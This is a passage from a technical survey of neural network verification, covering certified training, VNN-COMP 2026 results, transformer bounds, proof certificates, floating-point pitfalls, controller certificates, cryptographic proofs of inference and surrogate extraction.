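Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training rewards the right answer on each example, whereas certified training computes bounds on the network's outputs over a whole neighbourhood of the example and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The bounds are often computed by interval arithmetic because it takes little compute. This training favours weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight.

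Training in this way lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give results for seven-layer networks trained like this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary training easily exceeds 90% accuracy. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of them, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct under every such change. When the training aimed at changes of 8/255, which people can barely see, accuracy fell to 57.2% and the proved share to 35.5%.

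Verification still takes a lot of computation, even after certified training. A wider version of the 2/255 network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only 60.3% of images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it ran out of time on 14.3% of them, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network. The wider network may still be the more robust of the two, since it could be robust on some of the images where α,β-CROWN ran out of time.

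### VNN-COMP 2026

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and they run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Participants vote on the benchmarks. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245.

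The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 instances (94%) in the regular track, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It also settled every instance in the extended track. Vibecheck came second, with 92% of the regular track and no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak (also an organiser) created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came third and fourth, with about 79% and 78%.

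An entry called SuperSimple shows how much of this success depends on branching. It tries an ordinary attack to find a counterexample, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops without branching if the bounds are too loose. It settled 46% of the instances but proved only 544 properties, a little over a quarter of the winner's total. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of branching, because several benchmarks excluded properties that CROWN could prove by itself.

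A high success rate does not mean the networks are safe, because disproving a property also counts as a success. On some benchmarks most of the properties were false, and all 50 were false on the benchmark that tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone. The following results for α,β-CROWN also show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
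|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG16, a well-known image classifier, was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allowed changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. A small enough input change leaves most units fixed on or off, even in a large network, so these proofs don't imply that a verifier could handle larger input changes on the same network.

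Wrong answers remain a problem. Eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty, though penalties cover missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, a new tool, had 955, and its developer blames a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them.

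The penalties probably understate the number of false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can reject a claimed proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, yet SobolBox received credit for 204 of them in the regular track and only two penalties. Another disagreement, on a cruise-control benchmark in the extended track, remains unresolved. Of the benchmark's 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 and two other tools each reported counterexamples for 17, so at least one instance has both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample. No tool lost points. The counterexample is probably so close to the boundary that numerical error decides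 whether it counts.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a smaller contest, with seven tools in the final ranking, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, but penalties in 2026 reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. Success rates from different years are hard to compare because the benchmarks change, and the organisers are considering a fixed set for measuring progress.

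ACAS Xu gives a rough comparison of verification speed over time. In the original experiments, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the gain.

### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and less than a thousandth of VGG16's parameters. Their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one to make verification easier. Even so, these two networks account for 77 of the 209 regular-track instances that α,β-CROWN failed to settle. The designers had excluded the easiest properties and those that an attack could refute, and allowed 100 seconds for each remaining one. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200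 properties. But the benchmark is a weak test of a verifier's soundness because it leaves out properties with known counterexamples, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU unit. Each score is the product of a query and a key, both of which change with the input. The network then applies exponentials to the scores, so the calculation can't be split into on and off cases that are each linear. Treating the attention weights as independent also loses information, as interval arithmetic did in the two-unit network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens. Suppose a verifier has computed ranges of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4 for their weights. If it uses only these ranges, it can't prove that the first token gets the most attention, because the first two weights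 could both be 0.5. But attention weights sum to 1, and the three minimum values already do, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Several groups are working on tighter bounds for transformers. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei et al., 2026) uses adjustable bounds, much as α-CROWN does for ReLU. The method verified many robustness properties that earlier methods could not, and its advantage grew with network depth.

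Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They allowed every number in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, to change by up to 0.002, and asked whether the model's most likely next token could change. In 45 of 50 cases, their bounds showed that none of the 20 strongest candidates at the original input could become more likely than the original top token. When they included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, using a cruder bound for the rest, they could prove that the top token would stay the same in 20 of the 50 cases.

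These results fall short of strict proofs. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the original input and must allow for the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues estimated this error by sampling and doubled the estimate for safety, because the bound they could prove was much looser. Their attacks found no counterexample to any certified result, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst case.

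The property is also extremely narrow. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another, so the region around a prompt contains no other prompt, not even the same one with a comma added.

For the first layer of GPT-2 small, the method needs no sampled estimate, so its results there are proofs. With changes of up to 0.001, Zhang and colleagues proved in 70.2% of cases that the token receiving the most attention stays the same. Attacks succeeded in 27.3% of cases, so no method could have proved more than 72.7%. The second layer needs the sampled estimate again, and there the method certified 47.9% of cases, while 78.1% withstood attack. The gap between the share that withstood attack and the share certified was therefore 2.5 percentage points in the first layer and 30.2 in the second.

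The proofs about the first layer can still be informative. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in this layer that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove, for 60 sentences with a repeated name, that each head's main target would stay the same under changes of up to 0.0005. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head, but for only one sentence with the other. Inspecting the heads on single inputs would not have revealed this difference.

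The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to a property that users might care about. One of its two classifiers detects when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small classifier that follows, with its 128 hidden units. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning, converted them into numbers too, and drew the smallest box containing them all. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the right label throughout 418 of these boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers or the chatbot's reply.

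Another way to narrow the question is to fix a finite set of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer that performs one task and considers only a few candidate output tokens. A solver then checks claims about this circuit over the whole task domain, such as whether each connection is necessary.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most work on verifying transformers concerns robustness to small changes, not how often a model produces a rare harmful output. Proving that a chatbot never gives dangerous instructions would require a definition of "dangerous" and bounds that stay tight over every possible conversation. Current verifiers struggle to keep bounds tight through a few layers, even for inputs close to a single prompt.

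## Certificates supplied with a model

Anyone who relies on a verifier's result has to trust a large program that may have bugs, and checking the result with a second verifier means repeating the search. Computer scientists had already faced this problem with programs supplied by strangers, and one of their solutions was to have the supplier send a proof with the program.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) divides the work of showing that a program is safe between a code producer and a code consumer. The consumer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain memory addresses. The producer writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both the program and the proof. A simple routine turns the program and the policy into a logical formula whose truth guarantees safety, and the consumer checks that the proof establishes that formula. The consumer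 needs to check the proof only once, however often the program runs.

The producer does the hard part. In Necula's main example, hand-written machine code adds up a list of numbers, and the producer has to supply a loop invariant, a fact that remains true each time the loop repeats. Finding such a fact can take ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. The consumer needs to trust only the checker and the policy. If someone tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails. If the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too, because the consumer has a valid proof about it.

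The same division of labour suits neural networks, where the search takes a lot of computation. *BlockCert* (2025), for example, attaches certificates to mechanisms extracted from a transformer. The simplest certificates concern the weights directly and need only addition and multiplication.

### Adding up inequalities

The two-unit network of the previous section computes y = h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A producer who claims that y ≤ 3 can send three inequalities as a certificate:

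h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

x₁ ≤ 1

Adding the three inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ + x₁ ≤ x₁ + 3, so y ≤ 3. The checker must also confirm that each one holds. The last is part of the stated input range. The other two are the straight-line bounds on ReLU, which hold because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. The check doesn't depend on CROWN or on how the producer chose the inequalities.

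For larger networks, each inequality gets a multiplier. Let v be the list of all quantities in the network, and write the permitted inequalities together as Av ≤ b. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, defines a certificate for the bound gᵀv ≤ β as a list λ of non-negative multipliers with

λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β.

Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results proves the bound. In the example, every multiplier is 1. If the producer sent a 2 for the first line, the terms in x₂ would no longer cancel and the checker would reject the certificate.

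A Farkas certificate proves instead that no v at all satisfies Av ≤ b. It is a list λ of non-negative multipliers with

λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0,

so the weighted sum of the inequalities reads "0 ≤ a negative number". To use one in the example, assume a counterexample with y ≥ 3.1, which is the inequality −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −3.1. Adding it to the three lines above gives 0 ≤ −0.1, so there is no such counterexample. By a classical theorem, Farkas' lemma, every system of linear inequalities without a solution has a certificate of this form.

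### Proof trees

The bound y ≤ 2.5 is also true, but no choice of multipliers will prove it from the straight-line bounds, because those allow y to reach 3. The producer has to split the problem into cases, as a verifier does in branch and bound, and supply multipliers for each case:

- If h₁ is off, then h₁ ≤ 0 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these to half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
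- If both units are on, then h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ and h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂. Adding these to twice x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If h₁ is on and h₂ is off, then h₁ ≤ x₁ + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 0. Adding these to x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

Each case, combined with the assumption that y ≥ 2.5, yields the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5. The cases form a proof tree, with a Farkas certificate at the end of each branch. The checker verifies the certificates and confirms that the branches cover every possibility, which is easy when every split separates "on" from "off" for one unit.

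A solver such as NeuralSAT records facts to shorten its search, and these facts can have certificates too. For example, the multipliers for the first case above prove that h₁ cannot be off if y > 2.5. Gokavarapu proves that a checker can safely accept these certified facts, and bounds merged from several branches, as steps in a larger proof. The paper outlines experiments on the VNN-COMP benchmarks to measure how much search these steps save.

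### Verifiers that produce proofs

The proof-producing version of the verifier Marabou writes a proof tree when it establishes that a property has no counterexample. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) report in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proofs are often large enough to strain memory, and that users must switch off any optimisation for which Marabou cannot write a proof, which slows the search. The size of the tree depends mainly on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units.

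The checker can also be wrong. Marabou's checker is written in C++ and, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, calculates with rounded numbers. Rounding is harmless when a branch ends in the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5, but a result of 0 ≤ −0.000000001 may be due to rounding error. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes how researchers responded by building the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. They wrote it in a language that let them both run it and prove it correct, without floating-point imprecision. Newer verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees still have no certificates.

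Elboher and colleagues propose making proofs smaller by proving the property of a simpler network. The simpler, *abstract* network must allow every output that the original can produce, and usually some others. A complete proof then has two parts:

- If the abstract network has no counterexample, neither does the original.
- The abstract network has no counterexample.

In the two-unit network, one could replace h₂ with the interval from 0 to 2. The first part of the proof shows that h₂ always lies in this interval, and the second shows that h₁ plus any number from 0 to 2 is at most 4. This proves y ≤ 5 with one unit fewer. It cannot prove y ≤ 2.5, because at the input (1, 1) the abstract network allows an output of 4, although the real network returns 2. The verifier must then restore some detail and try again. In the proposed method, any fast verifier can do this search, and Marabou writes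 a proof only once an abstract network has passed. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller proofs but leave the implementation and evaluation to future work.

### Some true properties probably have no short certificate

One counterexample is enough to disprove a false property, but a certificate for a true property must rule out every possible counterexample, and no known type of certificate can always do so briefly.

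There is strong theoretical evidence that no such form exists. Computer scientists use NP for the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. In the class coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. As Katz and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, "does a counterexample exist?" is NP-complete. The opposite question, "is there no counterexample?", is therefore coNP-complete, which means that every question in coNP translates quickly into a question of this kind. The argument then runs as follows:

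1. Suppose every true property of every ReLU network had a short, quickly checkable certificate.
2. Then "is there no counterexample?" would belong to NP.
3. Every question in coNP translates into that one, so all of coNP would belong to NP.
4. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout shows that NP would also belong to coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, then in any certificate format, some true properties have only very long proofs.

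The 3-SAT networks of the previous section illustrate why. A single list of 100 true and false values can prove that a formula with 100 variables has a solution, but a certificate that it has none must rule out all 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists.

A more capable prover, human or AI, cannot find a short proof where none exists, but it can still find short proofs faster and switch to a style of argument that allows a shorter proof. For example, suppose the task is to prove that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes. A proof that only splits cases, one pigeon and one hole at a time, grows exponentially with n, while a counting argument takes one line.

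The limit concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so a particular network may still be easy to certify. Developers also have some control over this. Certified training, for example, favours weights for which crude bounds are enough, which keeps certificates short.

### The network in the proof and the network that runs

A certificate can be correct in every line and still mislead, because it concerns a function on real numbers. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

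h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000), y = h − 100,000,000.

In exact arithmetic y = x, so a short proof shows that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. But 32-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for neural networks, are 8 apart near 100,000,000. The computer rounds x + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000 for every x in the range, so y is always 0. Using exact fractions in the checker would not help, because the error is in the network's arithmetic.

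Trained networks rarely contain such an obvious case, but the discrepancy can matter on realistic ones. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 demonstration by Jia and Rinard that an attacker can exploit rounding to break robustness claims that a verifier had supposedly established. Rounding also depends on the order of operations. Adding 100,000,000, 0.5 and −100,000,000 from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, while adding the two large numbers first gives 0.5. Graphics processors may reorder operations for speed, so the same weights can define slightly different functions on different machines.

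One remedy is a safety margin. If an engineer can show that rounding changes the output by at most δ, then proving y ≤ t − δ over the real numbers guarantees y ≤ t on the machine. The margin doesn't help with properties that hold by less than δ, and deriving δ requires an exact account of how the computer rounds.

The organisers of VNN-COMP had to choose one account when they tightened their rules for counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues now run every proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software, on an ordinary processor. Under this rule, the network above would count as violating its specification, and a tool that had correctly proved the property over the real numbers would be penalised. The organisers acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its calculations, so counterexamples very close to the boundary could change status on another machine.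 Using one fixed version makes the verdicts reproducible, but they still depend on that software.

### What TorchLean proves, and what it trusts

Rounding is one of several reasons the running network can differ from the one in the proof. George and colleagues list others, including an export step that records only the operations from a single run, a wrong convention for padding an image, and a faulty mask that lets a language model use later tokens. In each case, a certificate may be valid for a different network from the one deployed. Their system, TorchLean, is built in Lean, a programming language and interactive theorem prover whose small core, the kernel, checks every proof. A user defines a network once and uses the same definition to run it, train it and prove things about it.

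Several parts of TorchLean come with proofs in Lean. One theorem shows that the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in training returns the true derivative for any supported network whose operations meet stated conditions. Others show that the bounds computed by interval arithmetic contain the network's real output. TorchLean also defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, and George and colleagues prove that the basic operations under this definition return the exact result, rounded, provided that nothing overflows.

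Users still have to trust several other components. No theorem connects the bit-by-bit definition to an actual chip. Lean's logic also doesn't cover the fast routines for graphics processors, Lean's own fast floating-point numbers, or an external library that bounds functions such as the exponential. TorchLean records these as assumptions, so readers can at least see what a guarantee depends on.

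The checked part is much weaker than the best unchecked tools. On 30 robustness properties of a small classifier of handwritten digits, TorchLean's own bound propagation proved 6, while an external program running α-CROWN reported 13 in about half the time. TorchLean does not assume that this program is correct, so its results become theorems about the network only after Lean has replayed the exported bounds. Even the 6 results depend on a Python script that converted the files and on Lean's fast floating-point arithmetic, which is on the list of assumptions.

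Checking can be very fast when the certificate is simple. For a linear classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits, the checker took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and for 318 of those the checker confirmed that the label was correct and could not change under small perturbations. Simulating arithmetic bit by bit is much slower. One stage in training a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds under the exact 32-bit definition, roughly 80,000 times as long.

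### Certificates for controllers

That controller belongs to a family of systems with a long history of certificates. A controller reads the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, and returns a command, which changes the next state. The property that matters concerns how this whole loop behaves over time. Let x be the state, u(x) the network's command and f the law of motion, so the state changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x, u(x)).

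A Lyapunov function V certifies that the system settles at a target state, taken here as 0. Within some region around the target it must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other x.
- ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) < 0 for every other x.

The last expression is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. V therefore acts like stored energy that drains until the system comes to rest. The guarantee covers every starting state in a bounded set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that lies inside the region.

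A barrier function B certifies that the system never enters an unsafe state. B must be at most 0 at every permitted starting state and greater than 0 at every unsafe state, and it must never increase as the system moves. A path from a starting state to an unsafe one would have to raise B from 0 or below to above 0, so no such path exists.

As an example, suppose dx/dt = x + u, so that any deviation from 0 grows without control. The network u(x) = 2·ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x) equals −2x, which gives dx/dt = −x. With V(x) = x², the rate of change is 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is negative except at 0. If the system starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and is unsafe beyond 2 in either direction, B(x) = x² − 1 is a barrier function. It is at most −0.75 at the start and at least 3 in the unsafe region. Because B also changes at the rate −2x², it never increases, so the system never enters the unsafe region.

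Finding V or B by hand is difficult for realistic systems, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the function. Training produces only a candidate, and a verifier must then prove that it meets the conditions at every state in the region. George and colleagues describe a workflow in which a program searches for states that violate the conditions and retrains the networks on them, after which Lean checks bounds on V and its rate of change. Unlike most certificates, a neural certificate is itself a verification problem to check, with all the difficulties described in the previous section.

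Instead of using such a function, many tools bound all the states the system can reach at each moment, which gives a guarantee for a limited time. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four such tools on 12 control problems. One problem involves a simulated drone with 12 state variables. Its controller, which has three layers of 64 units, must bring the drone to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, from any starting position and velocity within 0.4 of zero in every direction. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with a range of starting states a hundred times smaller in each direction.

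The controllers are small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers, yet some problems remain open. No tool proved that a docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target, although simulations suggest that it does.

All of these proofs assume the law of motion f and the way the controller connects to the machine. Three tools proved that a pendulum's angle would stay within the required range from 0.5 seconds onwards. The fourth, immrax, disproved the same property for the same weights. The three had modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specified, while immrax can only model one that reacts continuously. An engineer who relied on the proof but installed a much faster controller could therefore get a pendulum that violates the requirement.

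### Proving which model produced an answer

Companies already advertise cryptographic proofs of inference for AI models, which are easy to confuse with proofs of good behaviour. A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted model sees only the reply, and Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that the provider may save money by quietly running a smaller model. A proof of inference can rule this out. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights, and then proves that the committed network produced this reply from this prompt.

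Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take far less computation than repeating it. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. To test whether C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² steps, whereas standard multiplication takes about n³, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. *Range-Arithmetic* (Rahimi and Khalaj, 2025) uses a more elaborate randomized test, the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about the value of a polynomial at one random point. Rounding and ReLU are not additions or multiplications, so they need extra techniques. Soundness here means that a cheating provider fails with overwhelming probability, not with certainty.

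These methods now work on models that people use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) generates proofs for replies from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents, and the proof is 135 megabytes. Checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core and doesn't require the weights. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens. The proofs reveal some information about the calculation, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a secret model, so Solberg recommends the system for open models. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, 16 billion of which are used for each token. However, each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default and covers at most 1,024 tokens of context.

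Certificates supplied with a model also face the gap between the network that was proved and the network that runs. Solberg closes it by defining a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, with every rounding step specified, and requiring the provider to run that version. This loses some accuracy. On a standard text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

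Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that providers don't run such substitutes in production. Song's system instead lets them use ordinary floating-point arithmetic and checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation to within a rounding tolerance. This loosens the guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and pass every time. Song argues that the cheats providers are likely to attempt, such as switching to a cheaper model, alter much more than that.

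These proofs don't show that a reply is true or harmless. If the committed model produces instructions for a poison, the provider can prove only that the model produced them. Song also explicitly excludes cases where the model itself strategically shortens its reasoning. Still, cryptographic proofs could complement theorems about a model's weights. Such a theorem is of little use to customers who can't tell whether the website uses those weights, and a cryptographic proof would show them that it does. Both proofs would have to concern the same function, and a whole-number version of the model would be convenient because it leaves no doubt about rounding.

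Cryptography could also compress a long certificate. A producer who had found an enormous proof tree could give customers a much shorter cryptographic proof that a checker had accepted it, and customers would check only the shorter proof. The producer would still have to find and process the whole tree.

### Models that prove single answers

A self-proving model returns each answer with a proof of that answer. If a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105, the model replies with 21 and the equation 21 = 5·105 − 2·252. A checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers. It follows from the equation that every common divisor of 252 and 105 also divides 21, so none can be larger than 21. The user does not need access to the weights or an explanation of how the model found the answer.

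The guarantee that the checker never accepts a wrong answer holds in the worst case, whatever the question and however badly trained the model. How often the model produces an acceptable proof is only known on average, which testers can estimate by sampling questions. When a proof fails, the customer gets no answer but is not misled. A theorem about the weights would instead establish in advance how the model responds to every question in the stated set.

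This approach avoids the problem of computing tight bounds through many layers, since nobody has to analyse the network. It requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for arithmetic and for AI-written proofs in a language like Lean, but not for sound medical advice.

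## Extracted programs and verified surrogates

Verification tools work well on small automata, decision trees and short programs but poorly on neural networks. Researchers therefore often build a simpler model that imitates a trained network and analyse that instead. Building the simpler model is called extraction, and the model is called a surrogate. A surrogate's faithfulness is how closely its behaviour matches the network's.

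The value of a proof about the surrogate depends on what becomes of the network afterwards:

- An engineer can discard the network and deploy the surrogate. Every theorem about the surrogate is then a theorem about the system in use, and a difference from the network matters only if it makes the surrogate perform worse.
- An engineer can keep the network in service, prove that the surrogate's outputs stay close to the network's, and transfer the guarantee.
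- A researcher can treat the surrogate purely as an explanation, a source of ideas about how the network works and where it might fail. No guarantee about the network follows.

### Two transfer rules

Suppose the outputs of a network N and a surrogate S differ by at most e on every input in a set X, and the specification requires N(x) ≤ t. If someone proves the stricter bound S(x) ≤ t − e for every x in X, then

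N(x) ≤ S(x) + e ≤ t.

We call this the margin rule. The sloppy network from the first section approximates the maximum of two numbers, with an error of at most 0.853 when both inputs are between 0 and 10. The exact maximum can serve as its surrogate. The maximum never exceeds 10 for these inputs, so the network's output never exceeds 10.853, and a specification with a limit of 11 holds. With a limit of 10.5, the margin is only 0.5, which is smaller than the error bound, so the rule can't prove the specification. The network does in fact exceed 10.5 when the inputs are 10 and 0. A classifier needs twice the margin, because if each score can be off by e, the gap between two scores can change by 2e. The surrogate's top score must therefore lead by more than 2e.

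The premise that the outputs differ by at most e everywhere on X is hard to prove. It is itself a worst-case claim about the network, so proving it takes the same verifiers as any other such claim, with the same loose bounds and rapidly growing number of cases. The effort can still be worthwhile if one proof of closeness supports many later proofs about the surrogate.

More often nobody can prove closeness, and people test for it. Suppose the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Whenever the network fails on an input, either the surrogate gives the same output, and so fails too, or the two disagree. Therefore

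P(network fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + P(they disagree).

By the probability rule, a network's failure rate is at most its surrogate's failure rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Suppose an engineer proves that a surrogate fails on at most one in a million inputs, then compares it with the network on 10,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement. By the 3/n rule, the disagreement rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The bound for the network is therefore 0.000001 + 0.0003 = 0.000301, or about 3 in 10,000. A perfect surrogate would have given 0.0003, so the surrogate's proven failure rate makes almost no difference to the bound.

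The engineer could have obtained the same bound without the surrogate by running the network on the same 10,000 inputs and checking each output against the specification. If there were no failures, this would also give 3 in 10,000. Three million comparisons would lower the disagreement term to one in a million, and the same number of direct tests would lower the bound on the failure rate to the same level. As long as testers can recognise a failure, tested agreement plus a proof never gives a better bound than testing the network directly. The surrogate helps only if someone establishes agreement by a stronger method than sampling.

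### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates its state, a list of numbers, after each symbol it reads. A finite automaton also updates a state after each symbol, but it has only finitely many states, which makes it easy to analyse exactly. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses an older learning algorithm, L\*, to extract an automaton from a recurrent network. L\* learns a set of strings from a teacher that can answer whether a given string belongs to the set and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it errs.

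With a trained network as the teacher, the question about a single string is easy, since one can run the network on it. To answer the question about a whole automaton, the method works as follows:

1. It sorts the network's states into a few groups and treats each group as one state, which gives a second automaton.
2. It searches for a string on which the two automata differ, and runs the network on that string.
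3. If the automaton from L\* was wrong, the string goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the grouping was too coarse, the method splits a group and tries again.
4. It stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Weiss and colleagues point out that even when the two automata agree, the network may still differ from both. In practice, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard simple languages on which networks were trained. It recovered exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages.

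The extraction method never produced a usable automaton for one network, which had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The last automaton it proposed had 134 states and did little better than chance. But within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The fault was real because the network itself had accepted the string. A surrogate used only to suggest test cases can therefore be useful even when it imitates the network poorly.

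### Decision trees that replace a controller

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, an algorithm designed to replace the network outright with a surrogate. The network is a policy, trained by trial and error, that reads the state of a game or machine and picks an action. The surrogate is a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is the ball's horizontal position below 12?" that ends in an action.

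VIPER first lets the network play and records each state with the network's chosen action. It fits a tree to these records, lets the tree play, and records the action the network would choose in each state the tree reaches. It adds these records to the old ones and fits another tree. The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit, and a tree trained only on the network's games would not have learned to recover from them. VIPER also uses the network's estimates of future reward for each action to sample a state more often when the worst action there would greatly reduce that reward. At the end VIPER keeps the best tree.

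On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967. Both trees take the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, so a deployed tree would need another program to extract those numbers from the pixels on the screen.

Bastani and colleagues could prove more about a simplified Pong whose laws of motion they knew exactly. They used VIPER to extract a tree with 31 nodes that appeared to play perfectly. To check it, they gave a solver a formula stating that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillated and missed. Either adding one node to the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly fixed the fault. In each case the solver then proved,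 in under five seconds, that the tree never loses.

The original network did not have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. The theorem is about the tree, so anyone who kept using the network would gain nothing from it.

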